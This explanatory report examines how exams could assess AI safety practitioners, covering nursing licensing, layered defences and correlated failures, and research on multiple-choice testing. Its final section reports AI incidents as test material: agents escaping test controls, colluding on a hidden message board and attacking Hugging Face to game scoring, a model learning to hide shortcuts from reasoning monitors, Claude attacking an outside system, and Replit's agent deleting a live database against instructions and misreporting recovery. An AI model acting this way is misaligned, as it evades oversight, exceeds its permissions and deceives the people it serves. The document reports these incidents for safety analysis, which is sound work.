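Evidence for an exam can also go out of date when the exam changes. In 2015, Britain replaced the filmed clips in its hazard perception test with computer-generated ones. TRL's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* was the first attempt to check the new clips against the criteria used for the old ones, such as whether experienced drivers do better.

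### An unfolding case on the NCLEX

The case studies in the redesigned NCLEX, called unfolding cases, present information about a patient in stages, with six questions along the way. Each question tests one step in NCSBN's model of clinical judgment. Muntean and Betts (2026), in *Clinical Judgment Assessment*, explain the model and report how the new exam has performed.

The following invented case shows how the steps fit together. The patient is 68 and had bowel surgery two days ago.

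| Step | New information | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise cues | Temperature 38.6 °C, fast pulse, fast breathing, new confusion, sore wound, poor appetite, old arthritis | Which findings need urgent attention? The first four. |
| Analyse cues | She is passing very little urine | What could explain the findings? Infection fits them all, while bleeding wouldn't explain the fever. |
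| Prioritise hypotheses | Her blood pressure drops to 86/50 | What is the most urgent danger? Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. |
| Generate solutions | The surgeon is on the way | What should the nurse prepare for? Blood tests, fluids and antibiotics, but not a sedative for the confusion. |
| Take action | The surgeon orders all three | What comes first? Taking blood to identify the bacteria, as long as this doesn't delay the antibiotic. |
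| Evaluate outcomes | Two hours later, blood pressure 112/64, more urine, clear speech, temperature 38.3 °C | What shows that treatment is working? Everything except the temperature, which has barely changed. |

The old exam marked every question right or wrong, and the new one gives partial credit. On questions where candidates can select as many options as they like, they gain a point for each correct choice and lose one for each wrong choice, with a minimum of zero. In the first question above, someone who picks three of the urgent findings and the sore wound gets 3 − 1 = 2 points out of 4, and someone who picks all seven findings gets 4 − 3 = 1. Both would have scored zero on the old exam.

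On other questions, candidates earn a point for each correct answer. When a question links a cause to its effect, they earn the point only if they get both right.

The unfolding cases on the new NCLEX are still written questions. Candidates choose answers from a list and never have to notice a quiet patient at the end of a busy ward. But these cases resemble the written ones that predicted complaints in Canada, since both focus on decisions, and this is the best available reason to expect the new NCLEX to predict practice better than the old one.

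### What the new exam measures better

NCSBN's figures show that the new exam measures candidates more precisely, with a standard error (the typical distance between a candidate's score and their true level) about 20 per cent lower than before. Because error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the old exam would have needed about 56 per cent more questions to match this. The 20 per cent figure compares the exam before and after the redesign, so it doesn't separate the effect of partial credit from that of the new questions.

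Unfolding cases also save time. NCSBN took six cases, rewrote their 36 questions as standalone ones with the same content, and tried both versions on nearly 55,000 candidates. The first question in a case took 23.5 per cent longer than its standalone version, because candidates had to get to know the patient. Later questions took up to 44 per cent less time, and a whole case took about 27 per cent less. Standalone questions took around a minute each, so the saving is roughly a minute and a half per case.

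A candidate who misreads a patient's situation at the start may get several questions about that patient wrong, so the questions could overlap too much. NCSBN checked 111 cases for this, using answers from 90,000 candidates. The overlap was small. After allowing for ability, the typical correlation between answers within a case was 0.11, and it stayed below 0.3 in every case.

None of these results concerns patients. NCSBN's workplace evidence comes from newly licensed nurses, who say every year that the exam's cases resemble their work, and this is evidence about the exam's content.

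### Why judgment scores fell

When the new exam began, candidates scored much higher on the judgment questions than on the older knowledge questions. Judgment scores have since drifted down but were still higher in 2026, while knowledge scores have hardly changed. Registered nurses find it especially hard to decide which problem is most urgent.

Betts calls the drift a regression to the mean, which usually means that luck produced an extreme result and the next one was more ordinary. Luck is a weak explanation here because more than a million people have taken the new exam, and chance largely cancels out in an average over that many.

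Betts also suggests that nursing schools prepared students intensively for the launch and later did less. This explanation is more plausible. If the extra preparation taught students to think better about patients, recent graduates may have slightly worse judgment than those of 2023. But if it mainly coached them in the new format, the early scores were inflated and the decline doesn't reflect worse judgment. We can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

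Betts also mentions that many people rushed to take the old exam before it ended. If those were the weaker candidates, the first groups to take the new one would have been unusually strong. But those groups should then have done better on the knowledge questions too, and they didn't.

The drift could also come from how NCSBN measures the difficulty of new questions, which it does by trying them out on candidates during the real exam. Candidates who saw the first cases before schools taught the format may have found them hard, so later, better-prepared candidates would have looked stronger than they were. That advantage would shrink once NCSBN had tried out new cases on prepared candidates, even if nurses' judgment stayed the same.

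The two averages can converge even if different people do well on each set of questions, so the narrowing gap doesn't show that the judgment questions have become another test of knowledge. To find out, NCSBN would need to report how closely candidates' two scores correlate. Tamblyn and colleagues did this in Canada and found a correlation of only 0.14 between communication scores and written exam scores.

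Muntean and Betts, when asked, knew of no study comparing the new exam with patient outcomes. With separate scores for judgment and knowledge, NCSBN could test whether nurses with higher judgment scores later make fewer errors than colleagues with equal knowledge scores.

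## Do recall questions distort how practitioners understand layered defences?

Recall questions can let people who misunderstand layered defences pass an exam, but there is much less evidence that the questions cause the misunderstanding. Layered defences are several safeguards arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. AI companies depend on them, and a practitioner who overestimates what an extra safeguard adds could approve an unsafe system. Most of the relevant research involved students and health care staff, so applying it to AI practitioners is an inference.

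### Slices and holes

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes representing their weaknesses. Harm occurs when holes in all the slices line up and let a hazard reach people. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that some holes are active failures, meaning errors or violations by frontline workers. Others are latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed designs, which can exist long before an accident.

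The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends layered defences, also known as defence in depth, for general-purpose AI. It gives the example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections substantially although none works every time.

Suppose a chain of pharmacies runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about doses. Its layers might look like this:

| Layer | What it does | Possible latent failure |
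|---|---|---|
| Model training | Teaches the chatbot to give correct doses and refer doubtful cases to a pharmacist | Few training examples concerned children |
| Input and output filters | Block unsuitable questions and dangerous answers | The drug list behind the filters contains errors |
| Human review | A pharmacist checks answers before customers see them | The pharmacist uses the same drug list |
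| Monitoring | Staff look for patterns in complaints and records | Nobody collects complaints that customers make in the shops |
| Incident response | The company switches off the chatbot and warns customers | Nobody knows who may switch it off |

All these weaknesses could exist from the first day without hurting anyone. But the filters and the pharmacist depend on the same drug list, so one wrong entry can defeat both, a common-cause failure like the one behind the Merrimack Valley explosions.

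According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), nuclear safety engineers require layers of defence to be independent, so that a common-cause failure can't defeat several at once.

### What three safeguards are worth

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If the layers fail independently, a layer's worth is simple to calculate, because the chance that a hazard gets past all of them is the product of their failure rates.

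Suppose a filter with fixed rules, a second AI model and a pharmacist each check every answer the chatbot drafts, and each misses 10 per cent of dangerous answers. If the misses are unrelated, the share of dangerous answers that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from errors in the drug list that all three use. Out of 100,000 dangerous answers, each check misses 10,000, including 1,000 that all three miss because of the list. The other 9,000 misses are independent between checks, so all three checks miss the same answer in only about 73 cases (100,000 × 0.09³). In total, about 1,073 dangerous answers reach customers, or about 1 in 93, and errors in the drug list cause 93 per cent of them.

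The same arithmetic shows what a fourth check would add:

| Design (each check misses 10 per cent) | Dangerous answers that get through, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| One check | 10,000 |
| Three checks, no shared cause | 100 |
| Three checks, a tenth of misses shared | 1,073 |
| A fourth check that uses the same drug list | 1,007 |
| A fourth check that doesn't use the list and fails independently | 107 |

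A fourth check based on the same list prevents almost no further failures, while an equally fallible check with its own source of information prevents nine tenths of those that remain. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the extremes for ten layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail at once in 1 in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, and in 1 in 10 if they always fail together. If a tenth of each layer's failures were shared by all ten, the rate would be about 1 in 100.

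Testing each check separately can't show whether the checks miss the same answers, because each one misses 10 per cent either way. The team has to put the same dangerous answers through all three and count how many get past every check. With 1,000 test answers, they should expect about one if the checks are independent and about eleven if a tenth of the misses are shared, provided the test answers include drugs with wrong entries. Layers can also do better than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, if designers build each one to catch what the others tend to miss.

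### Shared failures in AI systems

Independent failures are hard to achieve even when people work separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance. Newer research on code from twelve AI models found the same pattern. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

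Dung and Mai compared seven methods for training or designing safe AI systems against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the methods take few resources to apply to current models: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. They list five conditions that could defeat all three, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

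Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory. They base it on reasoning rather than measured failures, and they leave out monitoring and other controls around the model. Their table suggests that combining similar training methods adds less safety than it seems to, but it doesn't suggest that a filter and a human reviewer will fail together.

### Two questions about the same idea

A recall question about layered defences might ask:

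*What does defence in depth mean?*

- A. One safeguard strong enough to prevent every harm
- B. Several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail
- C. Thorough testing before a system's release
- D. Training staff to avoid mistakes

The answer is B. A candidate who believes that failure rates can always be multiplied would get it right.

A scenario question could expose the mistake:

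*Three checks on a pharmacy chatbot each miss 10 per cent of dangerous answers. All three use the same drug list, and errors in the list cause a tenth of each check's misses. Out of 100,000 dangerous answers, roughly how many get past all three checks?*

- A. 10
- B. 100
- C. 1,000
- D. 10,000

The answer is C. A candidate who multiplies the three failure rates would choose B, one who thinks a shared weakness makes extra checks useless would choose D, and one who counts the drug list as a fourth safeguard might choose A. The examiner can therefore learn something about a candidate's reasoning from a wrong answer.

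Both questions are multiple-choice, so they differ in what the candidate has to work out. A recall question could also mention independence, such as by asking when it is valid to multiply failure rates. Once a scenario question appears in preparation guides, candidates can memorise its answer. The scenario above is also easier than real work, because it tells the candidate about the shared list, which a practitioner would have to discover.

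### Professionals who knew the picture

A person can know the Swiss cheese model by name without knowing how its parts relate. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed people at a health care quality conference in Amsterdam and on related websites. He showed them the picture with its labels hidden and asked them to tick statements about what each part represented. He analysed the answers of the 85 respondents who said they were very or quite familiar with the model, most of whom worked in health care policy or quality management.

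Of the 23 scored statements, 11 fitted the model and 12 did not. Respondents averaged 15.3 correct answers, compared with 11.5 from random guessing. The scoring inflated their results because leaving a wrong statement unticked counted as correct, so ticking nothing would have scored 12. On average, respondents ticked fewer than half of the statements that fitted the model.

| Statement that fits the model | Respondents who ticked it |
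|---|---|
| Plugging a hole makes the system safer | 89% |
| A slice is a barrier that protects patients from harm | 72% |
| A hole can be a latent error | 33% |
| Adding a slice makes the system safer | 32% |
| An active error is one of the holes | 31% |
| A slice can be a procedure that limits the consequences of an error | 16% |

The last result matters for AI products because incident response is a safeguard of this kind. But some of the low figures may be less alarming than they look. Perneger told respondents there were no right or wrong answers, and some may have ticked only the answer they thought best. Someone who thought plugging holes works better than adding slices could easily have left the second box empty.

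Perneger's survey is weak evidence about the whole profession, because the respondents were volunteers and answers counted as correct if they were compatible with Perneger's own reading of the model. It also had no questions about shared causes or whether respondents had studied for an exam. It does suggest that familiarity with a safety concept is a poor guide to understanding it. People who called themselves very familiar with the model did no better than those who called themselves quite familiar, and experience in quality or risk management made no difference.

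The Swiss cheese picture may mislead people about whether layers of defence fail independently. Perneger describes the holes as opening and closing at random, which suggests that they line up only by bad luck. Earlier versions of Reason's model included the workplace conditions behind errors, but the popular version published in 2000 left them out. Someone who learns only that version won't see from it how one cause can open holes in several slices. This matters in practice because, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* explains, the assumptions in an accident model shape how investigators analyse an incident, and so what they conclude.

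### Studying what the exam tests

An exam could make matters worse if people study only what it covers and learn lists of terms instead of how safeguards interact. Good evidence shows that exams affect what people study. In *Summative assessments are more powerful drivers of student learning*, Raupach, Brown and colleagues (2013) divided 534 medical students learning to read heart tracings into six groups. They varied how intensively the students were taught and whether the exam counted, and concluded that the exam influenced learning more than the style of teaching did.

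American medical students also organise much of their time around the licensing exam. *One test to rule them all* reports on focus groups with 23 students, who had come to see licensing exams as the most important part of medical school. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* cites a 2022 survey in which 70 per cent of second-year students used outside online resources daily or weekly. It argues that the first licensing exam encourages students to memorise commonly tested diseases and the facts associated with them. The survey does not show whether these students understood less.

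The evidence on whether question types change how people study is more mixed. In *Pharmacy students' insights on assessment tools and their predictive value*, 48 per cent of students said they prepared for written exams mainly by question-spotting, or guessing what would come up. But *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place* cites a 1971 study in which expecting a particular kind of exam changed neither how students prepared nor how well they did. Later findings conflict on whether multiple-choice exams lead to shallower study.

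Jensen, McDaniel and colleagues (2014), in *Teaching to the Test…or Testing to Teach*, compared question types more directly. They taught two sections of a biology course in the same style. Throughout the semester, one section answered memory questions and the other answered questions that required application and analysis. Both then took the same final exam, which mixed the two types. The section that had practised application and analysis understood the material better. The effect was small, according to *Testing Effect on High-Level Cognitive Skills*, and with only two classes, some other difference between them could have contributed.

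This supports using application questions in AI exams. But the study compared two kinds of question, so it can't show that students who practised with memory questions understood less than they would have with no practice questions.

### Physics students and their misconceptions

Physics teachers have the best-known evidence that students can finish a course and still misunderstand its central ideas. It comes from the Force Concept Inventory, which has 30 questions about motion and forces (*Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups*, 2015). A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of a few basic ideas, in which the wrong options are usually based on common mistakes. *Polarising questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2021) reports that one popular wrong answer is that a moving object must have a force pushing it in the direction of motion. In Newton's physics,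 an object keeps moving unless a force stops it.

*Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) collected scores on this inventory or its predecessor from 6,542 students in 62 introductory courses. Traditional courses relied mainly on lectures, lab work with fixed instructions, and exams on routine calculations. In interactive courses, students discussed problems and got immediate feedback.

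Hake measured each course by its normalised gain, the average improvement divided by the largest possible improvement. A class that rises from 40 to 55 per cent has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, so its normalised gain is 0.25. The 14 traditional courses averaged 0.23 and none reached 0.3, while the 48 interactive courses averaged 0.48. Students in a typical traditional course therefore learned less than a quarter of what they hadn't known at the start.

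Hake remarks in passing that under traditional teaching students' grades, "if not their understanding, may have flourished", but he didn't compare grades with inventory scores. *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems* (Kim and Pak, 2002) reports a similar finding. Practising exam-style questions can leave a misconception in place.

Hake's data can't show that the exams were responsible, because traditional and interactive courses also differed in their teaching. Teachers sent him their results voluntarily, which he admits favours outstanding courses. He also suspects that many teachers found weak results from traditional courses too embarrassing to report.

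Another of his results suggests that exam scores can reflect understanding. In 30 of the courses, students also took a problem-solving test that required them to understand the concepts. The courses' average scores on this test and the concept test had a correlation of 0.91, so courses that taught the concepts well also tended to produce better problem solvers. Individual students' scores may have matched less closely.

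The misconceptions also came before the exams. In the 1985 research that prompted Hake's survey, students arrived with common-sense beliefs about motion, and ordinary teaching did little to change them. The mistake about layered defences may have a similar origin. People learn at school to multiply probabilities for coin tosses and dice rolls, which are independent, and may then do the same with safeguards. If so, a recall exam leaves the mistake uncorrected rather than causing it.

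### Remembering the wrong options

Multiple-choice questions can teach people false facts because each one includes several wrong answers. In *The positive and negative consequences of multiple choice testing* (2005), people who had taken a multiple-choice test answered more questions correctly on a later test where they had to supply the answers. But they also gave wrong options from the first test as answers, despite being warned not to guess, and did so more often when they had read more wrong options.

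*Memorial Consequences of Answering SAT II Questions* (Marsh, Agarwal and Roediger, 2009) repeated this with retired questions from American school exams. People who did well on the first test benefited from taking it. Weaker undergraduates benefited less, and weaker high school students did worse afterwards than if they hadn't taken it. An AI exam could therefore do the most harm to candidates who only just pass or fail.

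According to *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, the benefit and the harm both shrank after a week but did not disappear. Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) concluded that the benefit outweighs the harm, and attributed the false facts to faulty reasoning rather than to the wrong options becoming familiar. A candidate who reasons their way to "1 in 1,000" may therefore be more likely to remember it than one who only reads it.

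Feedback reduces the problem. *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* (2008) found that telling people the correct answers, immediately or later, led them to remember more right answers and fewer wrong ones. ISACA's free practice quizzes explain their answers, so preparing with them should carry little of this risk. Exams carry more risk because issuers tend to report only a score, to keep their questions secret.

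### Confidence after passing

The idea that passing makes people overconfident has the least direct evidence. None of the multiple-choice experiments described above followed people who had passed a professional exam and measured how sure they were of their judgment. ACM warned that licences would create a false sense of security but didn't measure this effect. Perneger's survey comes closest, since how familiar people said they were with the model didn't match their scores.

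Exam results could plausibly add to this in two ways, though both are inferences. A candidate who answers "100" to the scenario question above may still pass, and would then have a credential in AI safety and no reason to doubt the calculation. A manager could also wrongly take the credential as a sign that the holder's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is sound.

### What practice questions do for learning

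Answering questions is also one of the best ways to learn, which is a good reason not to blame the exam format too quickly. *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* (Pan and Rickard, 2018) combined 122 experiments with 10,382 people. In each, some people practised by answering questions about the material while others reviewed it, and the researchers then tested whether the learning carried over to something different from the practice questions.

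On average, people who had practised with questions did better by 0.40 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.50. That puts the average person in the practice group ahead of about 66 per cent of the people who had only reviewed the material. The benefit depended on what the later test asked:

| What the later test asked for | Benefit, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The same material in a different question format | 0.58 |
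| Applying the material or drawing conclusions from it | 0.32 |
| Solving a new problem with a practised procedure | 0.29 |
| A different part of a practised fact | 0.22 |
| Material that people had studied but not practised | 0.16 |

The estimated benefit for unpractised material is so uncertain that it could really be zero. For layered defences, this suggests that practice questions on independence could help people notice at work when layers share a drug list, whereas questions that only ask for a definition of defence in depth would help much less. The experiments didn't cover safeguards, so this too is an inference.

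Learning carried over best when the later test had the same answers as the practice questions, when practice involved deeper questions or detailed feedback, and when people had done well in practice. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, Pan and Rickard often found no carry-over when none of these conditions held. Memorising definitions without explanations comes close to meeting none of them.

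Studies of multiple-choice practice have had mixed results. In *Supporting comprehension*, multiple-choice practice improved understanding of a text more than rereading did, while true-or-false practice did not. The researchers suggest that seeing several options side by side makes people compare them. But *Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching*, an experiment in a university course, found a benefit from short-answer questions and none from multiple-choice ones.

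### Facts and cases

Practitioners also need facts before they can use judgment. Someone who doesn't know what "independent" means can't see why a shared drug list matters, and someone who has never heard of output filters won't ask what they depend on. A short set of recall questions is a quick way to check this knowledge. The risk is treating a good score as proof that the person can also reason about how the safeguards interact.

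Higher scores on multiple-choice medical exams are associated with fewer patient deaths, but most questions in these exams describe a patient and ask what is wrong or what to do next. The medical evidence therefore supports multiple-choice questions about cases, but it is little help in judging questions on definitions, which make up a large share of the published sample questions for AI credentials.

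### How to test the claim on AI practitioners

Perneger surveyed health care professionals, Hake's scores came from physics students, and the experiments on wrong options also used students. None of this work shows how AI practitioners reason about safeguards, or whether an AI exam changes their reasoning.

A concept inventory on layered defences could test this fairly cheaply. *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory* (2025) describes building one by drafting questions, asking students to think aloud while answering them, and turning their mistakes into wrong options. Practitioners could do the same with problems like the pharmacy chatbot. The questions would need plain language, as in the physics inventory, so that a low score reflects a misunderstanding and not unfamiliar vocabulary.

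Researchers could then randomly assign practitioners to prepare with recall questions, prepare with scenario questions, or spend the same time reading the material. Everyone would take the inventory before and after. If more people wrongly multiplied failure rates after practising with recall questions, and the reading group did not change, the questions would be distorting their understanding. If the recall group's mistakes stayed the same while the scenario group's fell, the recall questions would only be failing to correct an existing error. Repeating the inventory several months later would show whether any difference lasted into their work.

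## What could an AI safety credential measure?

An AI safety credential could probably measure five skills that would have helped in recent AI incidents: judging which conclusions an evaluation supports, spotting weaknesses that safeguards share, setting a stop condition, handling an incident and stating uncertainty in numbers. It couldn't measure whether a practitioner has the authority to stop a launch or is willing to use it. In most of these incidents, the organisation's decisions mattered at least as much as anyone's skill.

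Job analysts can use the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954, instead of surveying practitioners about their tasks. They collect specific events that went well or badly and ask what somebody did or failed to do that made the difference. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases, The Decoder reports. Such a log would be a good source of incidents for job analysts. The incidents already public are a biased sample because nearly all are failures and most come from companies that journalists watch closely.

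### Missed warnings in agent tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got onto the internet despite its controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

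Staff had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people leading the response didn't know about the message board or what it meant. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations, and the agents had a new board within days.

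The decision on 27 June comes closest to showing a gap in individual skill. A well-trained engineer might have asked what the alert could mean at worst and paused the evaluation until someone knew. But that engineer would also have needed to know about the May observation, which the organisation was responsible for passing on. OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but didn't run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

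Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* reports that in three of more than 141,000 exercises, its model Claude reached the internet and attacked an outside organisation's systems. According to UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*, Anthropic ran the tests with an outside evaluator, Irregular, and a misunderstanding left internet access on. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident record, also attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments.

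A simple individual skill might have been enough here. Someone could have tried to open a website from inside the test environment before starting. But the two companies had to decide whose job that was.

### A training penalty at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (earning a good grade without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Developers read that reasoning partly to catch shortcuts, so penalizing it can teach a model to stop mentioning them.

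*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's figures from a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning and didn't contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

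If the signs in the solutions track the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80. Counting words in the reasoning would have shown a big improvement even though the problem got worse.

A skilled reader would doubt the 61 per cent and ask for a count based on the solutions. Preventing the accident depended more on Google's process than on individual skill, because someone has to check what a penalty applies to before an expensive run begins.

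### An intrusion through other companies' software

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). According to the Chinese news site Phoenix, which drew on the Washington Post, Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software and failed (凤凰网, 2026, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*). It then got in through commercial software that Anthropic used for sales and administration, and reached meeting records, salary details and internal chat messages.

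Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had limited access to its sales, personnel and IT systems, but not to its models, their code or customers' conversations with them. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the significance of the access and breaking the rules of its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum.

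Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's draft for the Post. He said that outside software is a hard problem for everyone, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. An individual can learn to list every outside tool connected to a system and what each can read, but the company has to make someone responsible for that list and let them disconnect a tool even if the sales team likes it.

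### A deleted database and a wrong refund policy

Ordinary companies have simpler failures. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database and wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically.

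A practitioner with basic training would have kept the agent away from live data, because an instruction doesn't prevent a model from acting. But Replit sells its product to people without that training. A credential would probably have done more good if Replit's own engineers had held it, because they could protect every customer at once.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered a chatbot that had told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy page ruled out. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A competent tester would have asked the chatbot the questions that bereaved customers ask and compared its answers with the policy. The airline also needed someone to repeat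 the test whenever the policy or the chatbot changed.

### Five skills and how to test them

Suppose that a shop uses an AI agent to approve refunds. An exam could test the five skills with tasks like these:

| Skill | Sample task | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Judging what an evaluation supports | A developer reports that its model's reasoning mentions shortcuts 61 per cent less often. Can the shop conclude that the model takes fewer? | No. The candidate asks for shortcuts counted in the solutions, and whether training penalised the reasoning. |
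| Spotting shared weaknesses | The candidate gets a diagram of a filter, a human reviewer and an activity log, with a list of who can change each. | One supplier's account can alter both the filter and the log. |
| Setting a stop condition | Write a rule for pausing the agent. | A measurable trigger, a time limit, a named person, and a default of pausing. |
| Handling an incident | In a 90-minute drill, three colleagues separately mention a complaint, an odd alert and an outage. | The candidate connects them, pauses the agent, keeps the records and warns the people affected. |
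| Stating uncertainty in numbers | The agent made no wrong refunds in 300 tests. How high could its error rate be? | Up to about 1 per cent, if real requests resemble the tests. |

METR's investigation would make good material for testing the first skill. It found that 700 of 1,200 agents joined an attack, but it studied only agents that used the message board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of them. A careless reader might miss this and conclude that 58 per cent of agents will join an attack. The investigators also state that their work didn't cover OpenAI's response or the later breach of its internal systems, and that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the transcripts. Exam writers could remove these warnings and ask candidates what is missing.

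The second skill is noticing when several safeguards depend on the same thing. In the pharmacy example, one faulty drug list defeated several checks. OpenAI's tests had a similar weakness, because agents that were supposed to be isolated all used the same software service. A harder version of the task would leave out the list of accounts, so candidates would have to ask for it.

OpenAI's new policy offers a model answer on stop conditions. When its monitoring produces the most severe kind of alert, responders have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and otherwise they should pause the activity. The staff had no such default on 27 June and had to decide whether there was a reason to stop.

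Any stop condition will sometimes halt a system that is working properly. An incident drill should therefore include harmless alerts, so that candidates can't get full marks by stopping everything. The drill is the hardest task to mark reliably. The Canadian clinical exam needed 10 to 14 cases for a dependable communication score, and 10 drills of 90 minutes would take 15 hours. Shorter drills would leave less time for a problem to develop.

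The answer to the last task is 1 per cent because an agent with that true error rate would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of making no errors in 300 tests. A higher error rate would make 300 clean tests less likely. An agent that made no errors in testing could still make 100 mistakes a month if it handled 10,000 refunds.

Examiners could also ask for probabilities and mark them with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose candidates estimate whether each of ten repairs to a system will work, and eight do:

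| Candidate's estimates | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent for every repair | (8 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.99²) / 10 | 0.196 |
| 80 per cent for every repair | (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 | 0.160 |
| 90 per cent for the eight that worked, 40 per cent for the other two | (8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.4²) / 10 | 0.040 |

Two confident mistakes badly hurt the first candidate's score. The last candidate does best because they can tell the good repairs from the bad ones. Ten questions are far too few for a real exam, though. Someone who is right about 90 per cent of the time, and says so, would still have about a 13 per cent chance of getting 16 or fewer out of 20 right. With 100 questions, their chance of getting 80 or fewer right would be less than 1 per cent.

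These five skills are only candidates for an exam. Nobody has shown that practitioners who do well on such tasks run safer systems. The list is also biased because it was drawn from failures. Plenty of teams may have ignored similar alerts or connected similar software without harm, and nobody investigated them.

### Authority and willingness

An exam can ask candidates whether they would delay a launch after a bad test result. Nearly all of them will say yes, because they know which answer will be marked correct. At work, the launch date may already be public, the boss may disagree, and the practitioner may have no power to delay anything.

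Pressure affects highly competent people too. METR's investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models. They wrote that their wish not to discourage AI companies from inviting outside researchers influenced their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A harder exam wouldn't have removed that pressure, but a legal right of access might have reduced it.

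After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, which significantly set back its research. Only the company's leaders could make that decision. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve its restart.

A certifying body could ask the employer for a written statement of the practitioner's power to stop a system, and for a record of a drill in which they used it. Such evidence would be useful, but it would describe the practitioner's current job and would no longer apply once they changed employer.

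### Disagreement among experts

An exam needs answers that experts agree on, and AI safety has few of them. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives three reasons why safety competence is hard to test: the right answer depends on the setting, nobody can prove before release that an analysis has found every hazard, and experienced engineers disagree for good reasons. Siddique expects five engineers to draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how a system could fail) for the same system.

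The first reason is a problem that question writers can mostly solve. In Siddique's example, an unexpected arm movement by a robot is a minor problem in a supervised factory, a serious one in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia. A fair question has to include the robot's location. ISACA's practice question about an unavoidable AI risk left out this kind of information.

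Medical educators use the script concordance test to score questions on which experts disagree. Suppose ten experts rate the risk of a failure, and six call it high, three critical and one medium. A candidate who answers "high" gets full marks, one who answers "critical" gets half (three divided by six), and one who answers "medium" gets a sixth. Critics object that this rewards agreement with the panel. In a young field, the panel's members may well share the same mistake.

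Medicine also involves uncertain diagnoses and different settings, but its exam scores still weakly predict patients' survival, so Siddique's reasons don't rule out a useful exam. Experts need to agree only on the questions the exam asks, and they probably agree that someone should check whether a sealed test can reach the internet.

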